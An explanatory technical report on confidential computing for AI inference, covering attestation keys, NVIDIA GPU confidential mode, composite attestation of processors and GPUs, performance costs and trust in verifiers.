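### Shared keys and later compromise

All confidential virtual machines on an Intel server depend on the same provisioning certification key. If that key leaks, none of the tenants' quotes can be trusted, however careful each tenant was with its own program. A thief can also use the key to certify a new attestation key and sign a quote for any program, as Chuang, Seto and colleagues did in *TEE.fail*. A verifier that accepts any genuine Intel machine will accept the forged quote, so a key stolen from a poorly guarded server could expose the prompts of users whose data normally goes to a well-guarded data centre.

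Intel also holds some of this key material. When an operator registers a server directly, the server sends Intel its platform keys, encrypted so that Intel's registration service can decrypt them. The service uses the keys to create the certificate and stores the encrypted copy. The Ritual engineer only suspected that Intel keeps root keys, but Intel's instructions support much of that suspicion for servers registered this way. Operators can instead choose indirect registration, in which Intel doesn't store the keys. The certificate shows which method they used.

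Even if every key is safe, a measurement only describes code as it was when loaded. If an inference program has a bug in how it reads requests, an attacker could send a request that exploits the bug and takes control of the program. The hash in the register would stay the same, so the next quote would still pass verification. The host can also influence a correctly measured virtual machine through inputs that no register records.

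Repeating an attestation doesn't reliably show whether a program has been hijacked since start-up. Manifold Labs makes each virtual machine attest about every 72 minutes, with a new random number each time, because Patidar and colleagues think a single attestation at start-up can become outdated. The repetition shows that the virtual machine is still running on genuine hardware, and it can reveal that the hardware now needs a patch. But each new signature covers the same boot measurements, taken at start-up. A program can add later events to the extendable registers, but an attacker who hijacks it has no reason to record the hijacking. Someone has to examine the measured code to judge whether it can withstand an attack.

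## How is the GPU brought inside the protected boundary?

A CPU's TEE covers the CPU and its memory, but the model's arithmetic happens on the GPU, a separate device with its own memory, firmware and debugging tools. The prompt and the weights can reach the GPU only over links that the host may observe or alter.

### Options for connecting a GPU

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to extend the protection to a GPU or other AI accelerator. These methods differ in whether the accelerator has its own TEE and which component can decrypt the data.

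In an end-to-end arrangement, only the GPU's TEE has the decryption key. The GPU either creates the key itself or gets it from a key server that has checked the GPU's attestation. Software on the CPU passes along ciphertext it can't read, so the CPU doesn't need a TEE.

In a two-TEE arrangement, the GPU shares a key with a program on the CPU. That program decrypts the prompt, re-encrypts it and sends it to the GPU. Because the program handles the decrypted prompt, it has to run in a TEE too.

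Builders can also attach a GPU that has no TEE to the processor's TEE. One way is to have the hardware let only the TEE's processor cores reach the GPU. Another is to treat the whole virtual machine as the TEE, so that any GPU assigned to it counts as inside, but then attackers can also target the machine's operating system and services. In both cases, data crosses the link to the GPU unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach "is not airtight", and it still needs a GPU that isolates its memory and disables debugging.

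| Arrangement | Processor side | Link | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| End to end, one TEE | Ciphertext only | Ciphertext | Readable |
| Two TEEs | Readable inside the TEE | Ciphertext | Readable |
| GPU attached to the processor's TEE | Readable inside the TEE | Readable | Readable |

The end-to-end arrangement depends on the fewest parts, because an attacker who breaks into the CPU gets only ciphertext. But the GPU would then have to do everything the CPU now does with readable text, such as tokenizing it. NVIDIA instead uses two TEEs, one on the GPU and one on the CPU. According to Gu and colleagues, its GPU protection can't operate without a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU. A prompt on an NVIDIA node is therefore confidential only if both NVIDIA's protection and the CPU maker's protection work.

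### How an NVIDIA GPU starts

NVIDIA introduced GPU confidential computing with Hopper. An operator switches it on with a setting that takes effect at the GPU's next reset, and the GPU then starts its internal processors in a fixed order.

The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware for the GPU System Processor, which manages the rest of the GPU. This firmware comes with NVIDIA's driver and passes through ordinary memory, where the host could alter it, so the security processor copies it in and checks NVIDIA's signature before letting it run. That firmware then loads and checks a second, larger piece of firmware. Another small processor, SEC2, starts last and does much of the work specific to confidential mode. Its exact place in the sequence is hidden inside the chip. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver code that NVIDIA has moved more of the start-up to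 SEC2 on Blackwell.

The GPU also derives a key for signing attestation reports. It mixes a secret fused into the chip with measurements of its firmware, so the key depends on the firmware that is running. The GPU's permanent identity key signs a certificate for this attestation key, and further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA's root. A verifier checks the certificates and the report before the virtual machine sends the GPU any work.

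### A private channel between the driver and the GPU

The GPU and its driver, which runs in the confidential virtual machine, need shared encryption keys, but every message between them passes through the host. They agree on keys using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard for authenticating devices and setting up secure sessions. SPDM uses a Diffie-Hellman key exchange, which lets both sides calculate the same secret from messages that don't reveal it to an eavesdropper.

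The driver and an H100 derive 44 session keys from that secret. Six protect traffic with the GPU System Processor and six protect traffic with SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each engine has four keys, one per direction for user programs and one per direction for the operating system.

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain how the encryption, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, protects each message. The sender combines the key with a counter that increases with each message, so two identical messages produce different ciphertext. The sender also attaches a tag calculated from the ciphertext and the key. If the host changes a single bit, the receiver calculates a different tag and rejects the message.

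The counter also prevents the host from replaying an old message. The receiver ignores any counter value sent with the message and uses its own. If the host records message 41 and resends it when message 58 is due, the GPU tries to decrypt it with counter 58, the tag doesn't match, and decryption fails.

Encrypted data waits in the staging buffer, which the host can read, until a copy engine brings it into the GPU's protected memory region. This region takes up most of the GPU's memory. Once a GPU computing engine has used the region, the hardware stops that engine from reading or writing outside it. A faulty program on the GPU therefore can't write a prompt directly into memory that the host can see. The copy engines can move data out of the region, but they encrypt it as they do so.

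Data inside the protected region is readable, because GPU memory is unencrypted on both Hopper and Blackwell, according to Verma and Drean (2026) in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*. Both work at Tinfoil, which runs models in confidential mode for its customers, and their account supports the cautious reading of the conflicting claims about Blackwell. They explain the design with a rule that anything leaving the chip must be encrypted. GPU memory doesn't quite fit that rule, since it is on separate chips within the same sealed package.

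NVIDIA's stated goals for the whole system include preventing interposers on the processor's memory bus from leaking data. NVIDIA's own hardware can't do this, so NVIDIA relies on the processor's maker to protect that memory, but neither Intel nor AMD covers interposers there.

### Blocked registers and debugging tools

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read and change a GPU's memory and control registers through address windows on the PCIe link. In confidential mode, a hardware firewall blocks this access to protected memory and most of the registers.

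Gu and colleagues tested the second window on an H100 by reading all 16 megabytes of it, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. Roughly 333,000 reads (7.94%) returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 1,042 did in confidential mode. This drop is a more useful measure of the firewall's effect than the figure in their conference slides, which say it hides 99.78% of the control registers. That figure overstates the effect because it is the share of reads that returned zero, and most addresses had returned errors even in normal mode. NVIDIA has not published what the remaining 1,042 fields do, and the researchers ask it to.

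NVIDIA also restricts maintenance access to the GPU. The management controller can still read the GPU's general health but can't reach a tenant's data. NVIDIA disables the JTAG port, a standard connection for debugging circuits, and turns off performance counters because they could reveal what a program is doing.

Developers need those counters to make their software faster, so NVIDIA provides a development mode in which all the encryption stays on but the counters work. A user therefore needs evidence of both the GPU's mode and its encryption of traffic.

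When a session ends, SEC2 can reset the GPU so that it deletes the session keys and wipes its memory before the host regains access.

### What IBM Research and Ohio State University found

Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, had to study this design from the outside, because NVIDIA keeps most of the firmware and the CUDA software closed. (CUDA is NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs.)

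Two of NVIDIA's drivers are open source, so the researchers added code to record which GPU processors the drivers contacted and which keys they used. They couldn't do this with CUDA, so they gave it a modified copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, and logged the calls. They then compared the records with NVIDIA's patents. All the tests used a single H100 in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD server.

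They identified six paths for data between the virtual machine and the GPU.

| Data path | What it carries | What the host could see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor | Setup and management requests | Unencrypted queue information shows activity; altering it could reorder, repeat or drop commands |
| Transfers through the GPU System Processor | Blocks of 8 to 4,096 bytes | Timing distinguishes large transfers from small ones |
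| Memory faults | Reports of program errors | A visible pointer shows that a fault has occurred |
| Unified virtual memory | Data that moves automatically between processor and GPU memory | One setup channel has unprotected queue information and completion signals |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | Commands are signed but readable, and completion signals are unprotected |
| CUDA | User data, weights and the model's calculations | Unknown |

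The command path had the most serious flaw. The researchers intercepted all its traffic and matched it against a list of 1,588 command types. The commands were encrypted, but the information about their position in the queue wasn't. A host could use this information to follow the GPU's activity and sometimes identify the type of command running. The host could also change the markers that show which command comes next. Each command would still pass its tamper check, but the GPU might run a valid command twice or skip it.

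Memory scrubbing has a similar weakness. The host can alter the signal that reports completion, which could make the driver treat memory as erased before it has been. The host can't alter the erase command itself, because SEC2 checks the command's signature.

None of this exposed a prompt or a model's weights. According to the slides, NVIDIA's design "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". This is only partly reassuring, because the researchers couldn't assess the CUDA path, which carries the prompts and weights. They saw CUDA fetch the right kinds of keys and inferred how it probably protects the data. An inference service therefore has to rely on NVIDIA to secure the path that matters most to it.

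The researchers reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team and don't mention a reply. They note that newer drivers add two keys used only for scrubbing commands, which NVIDIA previously signed with a key that also served other purposes. One new key signs the commands. The other could encrypt them, but the driver doesn't use it yet. The unprotected completion signals may be harder to fix, because SEC2 can decrypt data but can't encrypt it.

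The researchers attribute these leaks to the software's age. NVIDIA wrote much of it for a GPU that shared memory freely with the processor, and later had to adapt each path separately.

### Direct access without staging buffers

Chip makers are working on a design in which the GPU reads the virtual machine's private memory directly. The link hardware encrypts everything that crosses the link, so programmers no longer have to decide which items need protection. Gu and colleagues consider this a promising way to avoid leaving some data exposed.

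The design combines three standards. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) governs how a device joins and leaves a confidential virtual machine. SPDM authenticates the device, and IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) encrypts the PCIe link. A GPU would join as follows:

1. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine and contacts a trusted component inside the GPU, the device security manager.
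2. A trusted component on the processor's side, the TEE security manager, checks the GPU's identity and measurements against its policy. It passes the evidence to the virtual machine.
3. The virtual machine decides whether to accept the GPU.
4. If it does, the GPU can read and write private memory. The processor's IOMMU, a unit that controls which memory each device can reach, blocks devices that the virtual machine hasn't accepted.

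In Intel's version, TDX Connect, the TDX module controls which private memory an accepted device can reach, and a marker on each PCIe packet distinguishes trusted traffic. AMD's version, SEV-TIO, keeps a table of each device's security attributes in the IOMMU. Both the processor and the GPU must support the standards, and any PCIe switch between them must be able to forward the encrypted traffic.

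Direct access also enlarges the trusted computing base. With staging buffers, the processor limits the GPU to shared memory, so a compromised GPU could leak the prompts and weights it receives but couldn't read the virtual machine's private memory. With direct access, the security of that memory also depends on the GPU's firmware, its device security manager and the processor's access controls for devices. This changes little for prompts and weights, which the GPU has to read anyway. The greater risk is to secrets the GPU doesn't need, such as the private key that decrypts users' traffic, if they are in memory it can reach.

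The software for this is arriving in stages. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, has initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication. But according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's release notes for driver 590 list only staging buffers for Hopper and Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid wrote in June 2026 that support for direct access was not yet shipping on their B200 system, which used driver 595.

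### Several GPUs

When a large model is split across several GPUs, they exchange partial results many times for every token, so the links between them need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as one device and leave the links between accelerators out of scope.

On Hopper, NVIDIA's Protected PCIe mode gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the four NVSwitch chips that connect them. Encryption covers the PCIe links to the processor but not the NVLink connections among the GPUs. NVIDIA includes the switches in the attestation, so a verifier can check their configuration, but this doesn't stop someone from tapping the wires. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker who can intercept traffic at the switches or along the links may be able to read or alter it.

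Blackwell also encrypts NVLink. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell's links have their own encryption hardware, which runs at close to full speed. The feature reached customers later than the chip. One user in the thread couldn't get NVLink to appear in a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs and was told that an upcoming release would enable it on the B200. A later reply confirmed that systems with eight B200s worked with driver 590.

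NVIDIA assigns each GPU to one virtual machine at a time. This keeps an attacker from sharing a GPU with the victim at the same time, which many published GPU attacks assume. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a hardware list for its confidential container system, all the GPUs in a server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. A cloud company using that system therefore can't divide an eight-GPU server among several confidential customers.

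Ordinary AI clusters move data between servers using GPUDirect RDMA, in which a network card reads GPU memory directly. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this, so data has to travel from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. This longer route keeps the network card outside the trusted computing base, but it makes it harder to read prompts on one group of servers and generate answers on another, because the first group has to pass its intermediate results to the second quickly. If the network card and the GPU both supported TDISP, they could exchange data directly, but the virtual machine would then have to accept the card as a trusted device.

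NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, extends the protected boundary to a whole rack. According to VentureBeat, it encrypts every link among the rack's 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This would let a model too large for eight GPUs run inside a single protected boundary.

The *Supported Platforms* list gives a narrower picture of what operators can use:

| GPU | One GPU | Several GPUs | Encrypted NVLink |
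|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | Yes | Yes, in Protected PCIe mode | No |
| B200 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RTX Pro 6000 (server edition) | Yes | Not listed | Not applicable |

The list covers only NVIDIA's container system. It omits the newer B300, which NVIDIA used for its own tests and says supports up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink. It also omits Rubin, although NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Rubin as a supported platform and refers readers to the list for details. Support for a product family may not cover every configuration, so a buyer should check the exact combination of GPU, processor and software.

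### What the protection costs

Speed affects security because operators may switch off protection that is too slow, as NVIDIA did with NVLink encryption on Hopper. In 2026, four groups published measurements of the slowdown, all on Intel processors with TDX. Their results range from almost no slowdown to more than double the time per token.

| Test | GPUs | Model and serving software | Cost of protection |
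|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang | About 3% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, adapted SGLang | 1.5% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 34 to 39% of throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, adapted SGLang | 1.0 to 7.5% of throughput |
| Verma and Drean | B300s | Models up to Kimi K2.6, TensorRT-LLM | As little as 1% more time per token |
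| Verma and Drean | B300s and H200s | Several models, standard vLLM | 30% to over 100% more time per token |

The fourth study, *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), measured a much larger slowdown on Hopper. It ran the small model Llama 3.1 8B on one H200. Protection cut throughput by 62.8% at worst and by 35.0% with the largest batches, when the server handled 64 requests together. The study used TensorRT-LLM, as Verma and Drean did, but a much older version.

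The arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost the same speed with or without protection. The delay comes from communication with the CPU, which launches each kernel, a small program such as one matrix multiplication. Asad and Grunseid found that protection raised the launch time on a B200 from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Most of the increase comes from the protected channel for commands, and little of it from encrypting the data.

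The added time for each round of token generation is therefore roughly:

`added time = number of launches × 12.3 microseconds`

The two researchers tested the formula with Qwen3.5-9B on one B200, handling eight requests at a time. Their serving software made about 185 launches per round, for which the formula predicts a delay of about 2.28 milliseconds. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. At eight tokens per round, each round took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51, which is 2.28 milliseconds longer.

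Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of launches as a "CUDA graph" and replaying it with a single command. In a synthetic test with 181 launches per round, protection made each round 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one. Larger batches also help, because they spread the fixed delay over more tokens. The relative slowdown is greater for small models, because each round contains less arithmetic.

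Another delay arises when the GPU returns a token. Normally, the serving software starts copying the token and prepares the next round while the copy finishes. In confidential mode, the copy can hold up the whole program, leaving the GPU idle. Adapted software gives the copy to a separate worker so the main program can continue. With this and other changes, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of at most 0.6% for Qwen2.5-72B on one B200 with up to 32 simultaneous requests. The 34 to 39% loss came from a different, much smaller model, so the two figures aren't a strict before-and-after comparison.

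Even with adapted software, the performance loss depends on the length of the answers. On MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, the loss was 14.4% for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048 tokens. Reading the prompt requires heavy traffic among the GPUs, and a long answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens. A service that classifies documents with one-word answers should therefore expect a larger loss than one that writes reports. Only two of the 14 combinations of load and prompt length in NVIDIA's own results reach the 98% of normal performance that the company advertises.

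Researchers disagree about why protection slows communication among GPUs. Asad and Grunseid attribute the slowdown to NVLink encryption and treat it as something software can't remove. On their B200s, the encrypted links lost 10 to 18% of their bandwidth, and the delay for a short message rose from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds. But Verma and Drean found that protection added a similar delay on Hopper, which doesn't encrypt these links. It added 9 to 13 microseconds to each exchange on Hopper and 10 to 15 on Blackwell.

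That comparison is good evidence that encryption isn't the main cause of the delay. Verma and Drean suspect a fixed setup step in NVIDIA's closed firmware. If they are right, NVIDIA may be able to reduce the delay with a firmware update while keeping encryption between the GPUs. Encryption may still explain part of the lost bandwidth, since large transfers kept 89% of their normal speed on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper.

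## How are several attestations joined into one verdict?

An NVIDIA node produces at least two attestations. The processor's quote comes with certificates that lead to its maker's root certificate, and each GPU's report comes with certificates that lead to NVIDIA's. All the signatures can be valid even if the processor and the GPUs are in different servers. An operator could send a hospital a quote from one machine and a GPU report from another, and each would pass its own maker's checks.

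The hospital therefore needs a binding, a cryptographic link showing that the pieces of evidence belong together. It also needs a single verdict, because its software either sends the patient's record or doesn't. Composite attestation means drawing one verdict from the attestations of several components.

### Who does what

Most work on this problem uses the vocabulary of *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, published in 2023.

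It defines two roles besides the verifier and the relying party. The attester is a device that produces evidence about itself, and the endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches that the attester can produce reliable evidence. The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, such as the measurements that approved firmware should have, and issues an attestation result. When a hospital uses a confidential node, the node is the attester, the hospital's software is the relying party, and the chip makers are endorsers that also supply many of the reference values.

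The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. A verifier might accept a server that lacks a recent patch, while the policy of a hospital relying on that verdict forbids sending patient records to the server.

The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the passport model, the node obtains a result from the verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the background-check model, the node gives its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and gets the result back.

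The IETF calls a machine with several attesters a composite device. Its example is a large network router with several slots, each of which produces its own evidence. Only the main slot, called the lead attester, can contact the verifier. It collects evidence from the other slots and adds evidence about the router's overall layout, which a relying party can't learn from the individual reports.

### One signed bundle or separate reports

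Servers usually have no lead attester. According to *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad, 2026), a verifier currently contacts each device separately, receives a signed response from each, and has to work out for itself how the devices fit together.

A draft by Microsoft and NVIDIA engineers proposes adding a lead attester, such as the server's root-of-trust chip. This chip signs one token containing its own measurements and a hash of each device's evidence. The full evidence is sent with the token, and each device's evidence keeps its own signature. The verifier supplies a fresh random number, called a nonce, which must appear in both the token and every device's evidence, so nobody can mix current evidence with old.

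The program that collects the evidence doesn't have to be trustworthy. If it alters a GPU's report, the hash no longer matches. But it could leave out a GPU before the lead attester signs, or give one device another's label. The verifier can catch either only if it has a separate, trusted list of the devices the server should contain. Even then, the token doesn't prove where a device is or stop an attacker from relaying bus messages to a device elsewhere. The draft also doesn't cover attestation to a cloud company's customers, so it helps the operator more than the hospital.

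The IETF's architecture doesn't specify whether each component must sign its evidence, or whether the lead attester checks the evidence or only passes it on. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) tries to sort out the possibilities. In an old PC, the main processor could read an expansion card's memory and report on the card itself. A modern PCIe device has its own firmware, which could return whatever data would pass the processor's check, so the device has to produce its own signed evidence.

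Richardson and colleagues also separate checking each component from checking the arrangement, since every component present can pass its own check while the system lacks one it needs. In their draft, the entry for a trusted hardware path between components, the point that matters most here, is marked "TBD".

### A processor and a GPU, step by step

In an NVIDIA node, the confidential virtual machine can do the lead attester's job. The processor measures its software, and its driver shares encryption keys with the GPU. A composite check on an Intel machine could work as follows:

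1. The verifier sends a fresh nonce.
2. The driver in the virtual machine opens its encrypted session with the GPU and requests a report. The GPU puts the nonce in the report and signs it.
3. Software in the virtual machine hashes the nonce, the GPU's report and a newly created public key together. It places the hash in the quote's data field, which holds 64 bytes.
4. The quoting enclave signs the quote, which contains the virtual machine's measurements and the hash.
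5. The verifier checks both sets of signatures and compares the measurements with the reference values. It then recalculates the hash from the GPU report it received.
6. If everything matches, the verifier issues one signed result, and the relying party uses the public key to encrypt its secret.

Step 3 supplies the binding:

`quote data = hash(nonce, GPU report, public key)`

If the operator swaps in a different GPU report, the hash changes and no longer matches the one the processor signed. Each part of the check prevents a different fraud:

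| If the check omits | The operator could |
|---|---|
| The nonce | Present old evidence from before a change to the machine |
| The GPU report in the hash | Combine a good quote with another machine's GPU report |
| The public key in the hash | Substitute its own key and read the secret |
| The reference values | Run the wrong software on genuine chips |

A shared nonce can't replace the hash. The operator could forward the same nonce to two machines and collect a fresh report from each.

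The hash shows that the measured software accepted a particular GPU's report, but it doesn't show where that GPU is. The host carries the messages and could relay them to a GPU in another building. The encrypted session still protects the prompt if the driver confirms that the GPU that signed the report also holds the other end of the session, because then only that GPU can decrypt the data, wherever it is. Some designs could therefore put a hash of the session's key exchange in the quote. Whichever hash is used, the binding is only as reliable as the software that creates it, so the processor's measurements have to cover that software, including the driver.

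### What Intel's composite token contains

Intel (2026) describes a composite mode of Intel Trust Authority, its verification service. A client program in the virtual machine collects the TDX quote and the GPU reports separately and sends them to the service together. The service checks the quote and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a signed token. Intel's service checks the token's signature and puts NVIDIA's findings into its own token.

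The composite token has two main parts:

| Part | Main contents |
|---|---|
| TDX | Measurements of the virtual machine and the TDX module, debug setting, patch status, relevant security advisories |
| GPUs (up to eight) | One overall pass or fail; for each GPU, its model and identifier, debug setting, driver and firmware versions, certificate status, and whether its measurements match |

The overall pass-or-fail result covers only the GPUs. In Intel's sample composite token, the GPUs pass, but the processor's patch status is "OutOfDate" and six advisories apply to it. A relying party that checked only for a valid token, or only the GPU result, would miss the processor's status and advisories.

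The sample also has no field that records whether the processor and the GPUs are linked. Its TDX part includes a nonce and a public key from the virtual machine, but no hash of a GPU report. In Intel's architecture, the GPU can be on a remote server if its driver runs there too. The token therefore shows that all the parts passed verification in one request, but not that they are in the same machine. A customer who wants proof of a link between the processor and the GPUs has to check that the measured software creates that link.

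### The draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA

In *Challenges of Remote Attestation for Confidential Computing (CC) Workloads* (February 2026), Arm engineer Deshpande noted that existing formats for attestation results needed changes to express how the checked components are connected. The slides also list two questions that any composite scheme has to answer: who owns the policy for the combined evidence, and how to decide which workload may be combined with which platform.

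Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have since proposed a partial answer for TDX virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for the verifier's result, so that a relying party can use several verifiers without writing new software for each. A result has separate parts for the TDX hardware, the virtual machine's software and each GPU, and can include a temporary public key for delivering secrets.

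Each GPU part also has a field that records the purpose of the check. A GPU can produce attestations for the operator's maintenance systems as well as for a confidential virtual machine, and the field keeps a relying party from accepting one kind in place of the other.

The draft's basic rule is "all-or-nothing". A relying party should release secrets only when the verifier has established that every component is trusted and bound to the others. The draft doesn't cover partial trust, such as accepting seven good GPUs out of eight.

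But the field that reports the binding is optional, and its value can be "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft also doesn't define what proof a verifier needs before it writes "true". A relying party that wants the all-or-nothing rule has to reject every result without a "true" in this field and find out what proof its verifier requires.

Two assumptions limit where the format applies:

- **The components never change.** The operator must not add a GPU while the virtual machine is running, because a result describes only the moment when the evidence was collected. Any change requires a new attestation.
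- **GPUs don't share secrets with each other.** The draft assumes that the system forbids confidential data from passing between GPUs over links such as NVLink.

Because of the assumption about NVLink, the draft's trust model doesn't cover an AI model split across several GPUs, even on Blackwell servers that encrypt those links.

In the draft's sample result, the TDX part has the favourable status "affirming" but the patch status "OutOfDate", so a relying party needs its own policy here too. The sample is valid for eight hours, compared with five minutes for Intel's sample token, so a relying party that cares about recent changes may also want to limit a result's age.

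Kostal and colleagues submitted the latest version on 19 July 2026, and it expires on 20 January 2027 unless they renew it. It is an individual proposal for an informational document, not an IETF standard, and it can change at any time.

### CENSUS's test on Google Cloud

*Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) tests whether a cloud customer could extend attestation from the processor to the GPU. CENSUS, the Athens security company behind the paper, had early access to Google Cloud servers with Intel TDX processors and NVIDIA H100 GPUs.

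Intel's composite mode didn't work on Google Cloud at the time because of compatibility problems. According to Intel's June 2026 documentation, it now supports certain cloud companies, which the documentation doesn't name. CENSUS linked the two attestations itself:

1. The client sent a nonce to a server program in the confidential virtual machine.
2. The program created a key pair and a certificate. It requested a TDX quote containing the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
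3. The client checked the quote's signatures, measurements, nonce and certificate hash.
4. The client opened an encrypted connection and confirmed that the program at the other end used the same certificate.
5. The program created a second nonce and confirmed that the GPU was in confidential mode and not in development mode. It then obtained an attestation token for the GPU through NVIDIA's service.
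6. The client checked NVIDIA's token and uploaded its work over the same connection.

In this design, the certificate links the quote to the GPU's report by showing that NVIDIA's token was sent from inside the attested virtual machine. The quote itself contains no hash of the report. The client has to trust the server program to have queried the GPU it will use and to have obtained fresh evidence from it, since the program, not the client, chose the second nonce. That trust is reasonable only if the client has checked the program's code and the quote's measurements cover that code.

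The basic attestation procedures worked as expected, but CENSUS couldn't trace every measurement back to code it could inspect:

| Component | What CENSUS could check | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel image | Its calculated measurement matched the quote | One register that it didn't calculate in advance |
| Google's virtual firmware | Google's tool reproduced the measurement | What the firmware does, since Google doesn't publish the source |
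| Intel's quoting enclave | A copy built from source matched Intel's | |
| TDX module | The quote included its measurement | Whether that measurement matches any public source code |
| GPU firmware | NVIDIA's service checked its measurements | |
| GPU driver | | The GPU's report doesn't attest to the driver's integrity |

The GPU's report does not cover the driver, and this gap matters most for the binding. CENSUS warns that a malicious driver could tamper with the setup of the encrypted session while the GPU ran approved firmware and produced a valid report. The customer has to cover the driver through the processor's attestation, for example by having the virtual machine check its whole file system against a measured hash.

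The GPU also had to enter a "ready" state after each restart before it would accept work. This state doesn't appear in the attestation report, so the client again had to rely on the server program to check it.

### Trust in the verifier

A relying party that accepts a verifier's result checks the verifier's signature instead of the hardware's signatures, so a dishonest or faulty verifier can approve a bad machine even if every chip works correctly. The IETF architecture assumes that the relying party has stored the verifier's key in advance and that nobody has since compromised the verifier. For stronger security, the relying party can first require the verifier to attest to its own software, but must then check that attestation itself.

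CENSUS recommends comparing Intel's token with the original quote. A client that skips this comparison moves its root of trust from the hardware to Intel's online service. CENSUS found a bug, which it reported to Intel and describes as non-malicious.

Using several verifiers can make this problem worse. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains why a composite device often needs them. One company may lack the knowledge to check every component, and a chip maker may not want to share its reference values. A lead verifier can send each piece of evidence to a specialist and combine the answers, as Intel Trust Authority does with NVIDIA's service. An attacker who takes over the lead verifier can approve bad evidence or combine honest answers wrongly, so Deshpande and colleagues call the lead verifier a single point of failure. The verifiers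 can instead pass the evidence along a chain, but then any one of them can block or manipulate the process.

Depending on two services also affects availability. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel Trust Authority doesn't issue a composite token, and a node that needs the token to get its decryption keys can't start work.

Local verification removes some of this dependence, but how much depends on where the verifier runs:

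| Who checks the evidence | What the relying party must trust besides the chips | What the check still needs from the makers |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's service and NVIDIA's service | Both services | Both services must be online |
| Intel's service with a local GPU verifier | Intel's service and its GPU verifier | NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status |
| The relying party | Its own verification software | Certificates, revocation data and reference values from both makers |

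Intel offers the second arrangement, in which "local" means local to Intel's service, not to the customer. This removes the call to NVIDIA's attestation service, but Intel still decides the verdict.

CENSUS also checked TDX quotes without Intel Trust Authority. It downloaded Intel's certificates, patch data and revocation lists, then checked the signatures and measurements with an open-source library. This takes more work, but it keeps the online verifier out of the trusted computing base and lets the customer set its own rules, such as how soon to reject an unpatched server. The checking software can still contain mistakes. The serious flaw that Intel disclosed in August 2026 was in a library that customers could run themselves.

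A verifier can also run inside the node, where the virtual machine checks the GPU's evidence before using the GPU. Richardson and colleagues note that the node should measure and report this verifier too. Otherwise, the operator could replace it with a program that approves any GPU, and the relying party would receive a correctly signed quote from a machine that had never checked its GPU.

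## When does combining components strengthen a guarantee, and when does it weaken it?

A node passes a composite check only if every part passes. Whether extra parts make the node safer depends on how many of them an attacker has to defeat. To expose a secret prompt, an attacker usually has to defeat only one.

Confidentiality fails if any part that handles readable data fails, such as a GPU or the software in the virtual machine. It also fails if a part that attests that one of these is genuine fails, because someone who steals the right signing key can make a fake GPU look genuine and read the prompts sent to it.

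Suppose each part has its own chance of failing within a year, p1 to pn, and the failures are independent. The prompt stays secret only if every part holds, so:

`chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − p1) × (1 − p2) × ... × (1 − pn)`

In an invented example, the processor's TEE has a 2% chance of failing, the GPU 2%, the verification service 1% and the software inside the virtual machine 5%. If the failures are independent and any one of them causes a leak, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 9.7%, almost twice the figure for the weakest part. A flawless processor would only reduce it to 7.8%, while halving the software's risk would reduce it to 7.3%.

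### Shared secrets and checked answers

Adding components can strengthen integrity, because users can check an answer by asking for it more than once. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* contrasts this with confidentiality in networks with many operators. If several operators run the same program, one honest operator is enough to reveal a false answer. But if they all hold the same secret, each one is another place it can leak from.

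Suppose five operators run the same model on the same prompt, and each has an independent 3% chance of being under an attacker's control. The prompt leaks if the attacker controls any of them, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1%. If a user accepts an answer only when all five agree, the attacker must control all five to fool the user, which has a probability of 0.03⁵, or about 2 in 100 million.

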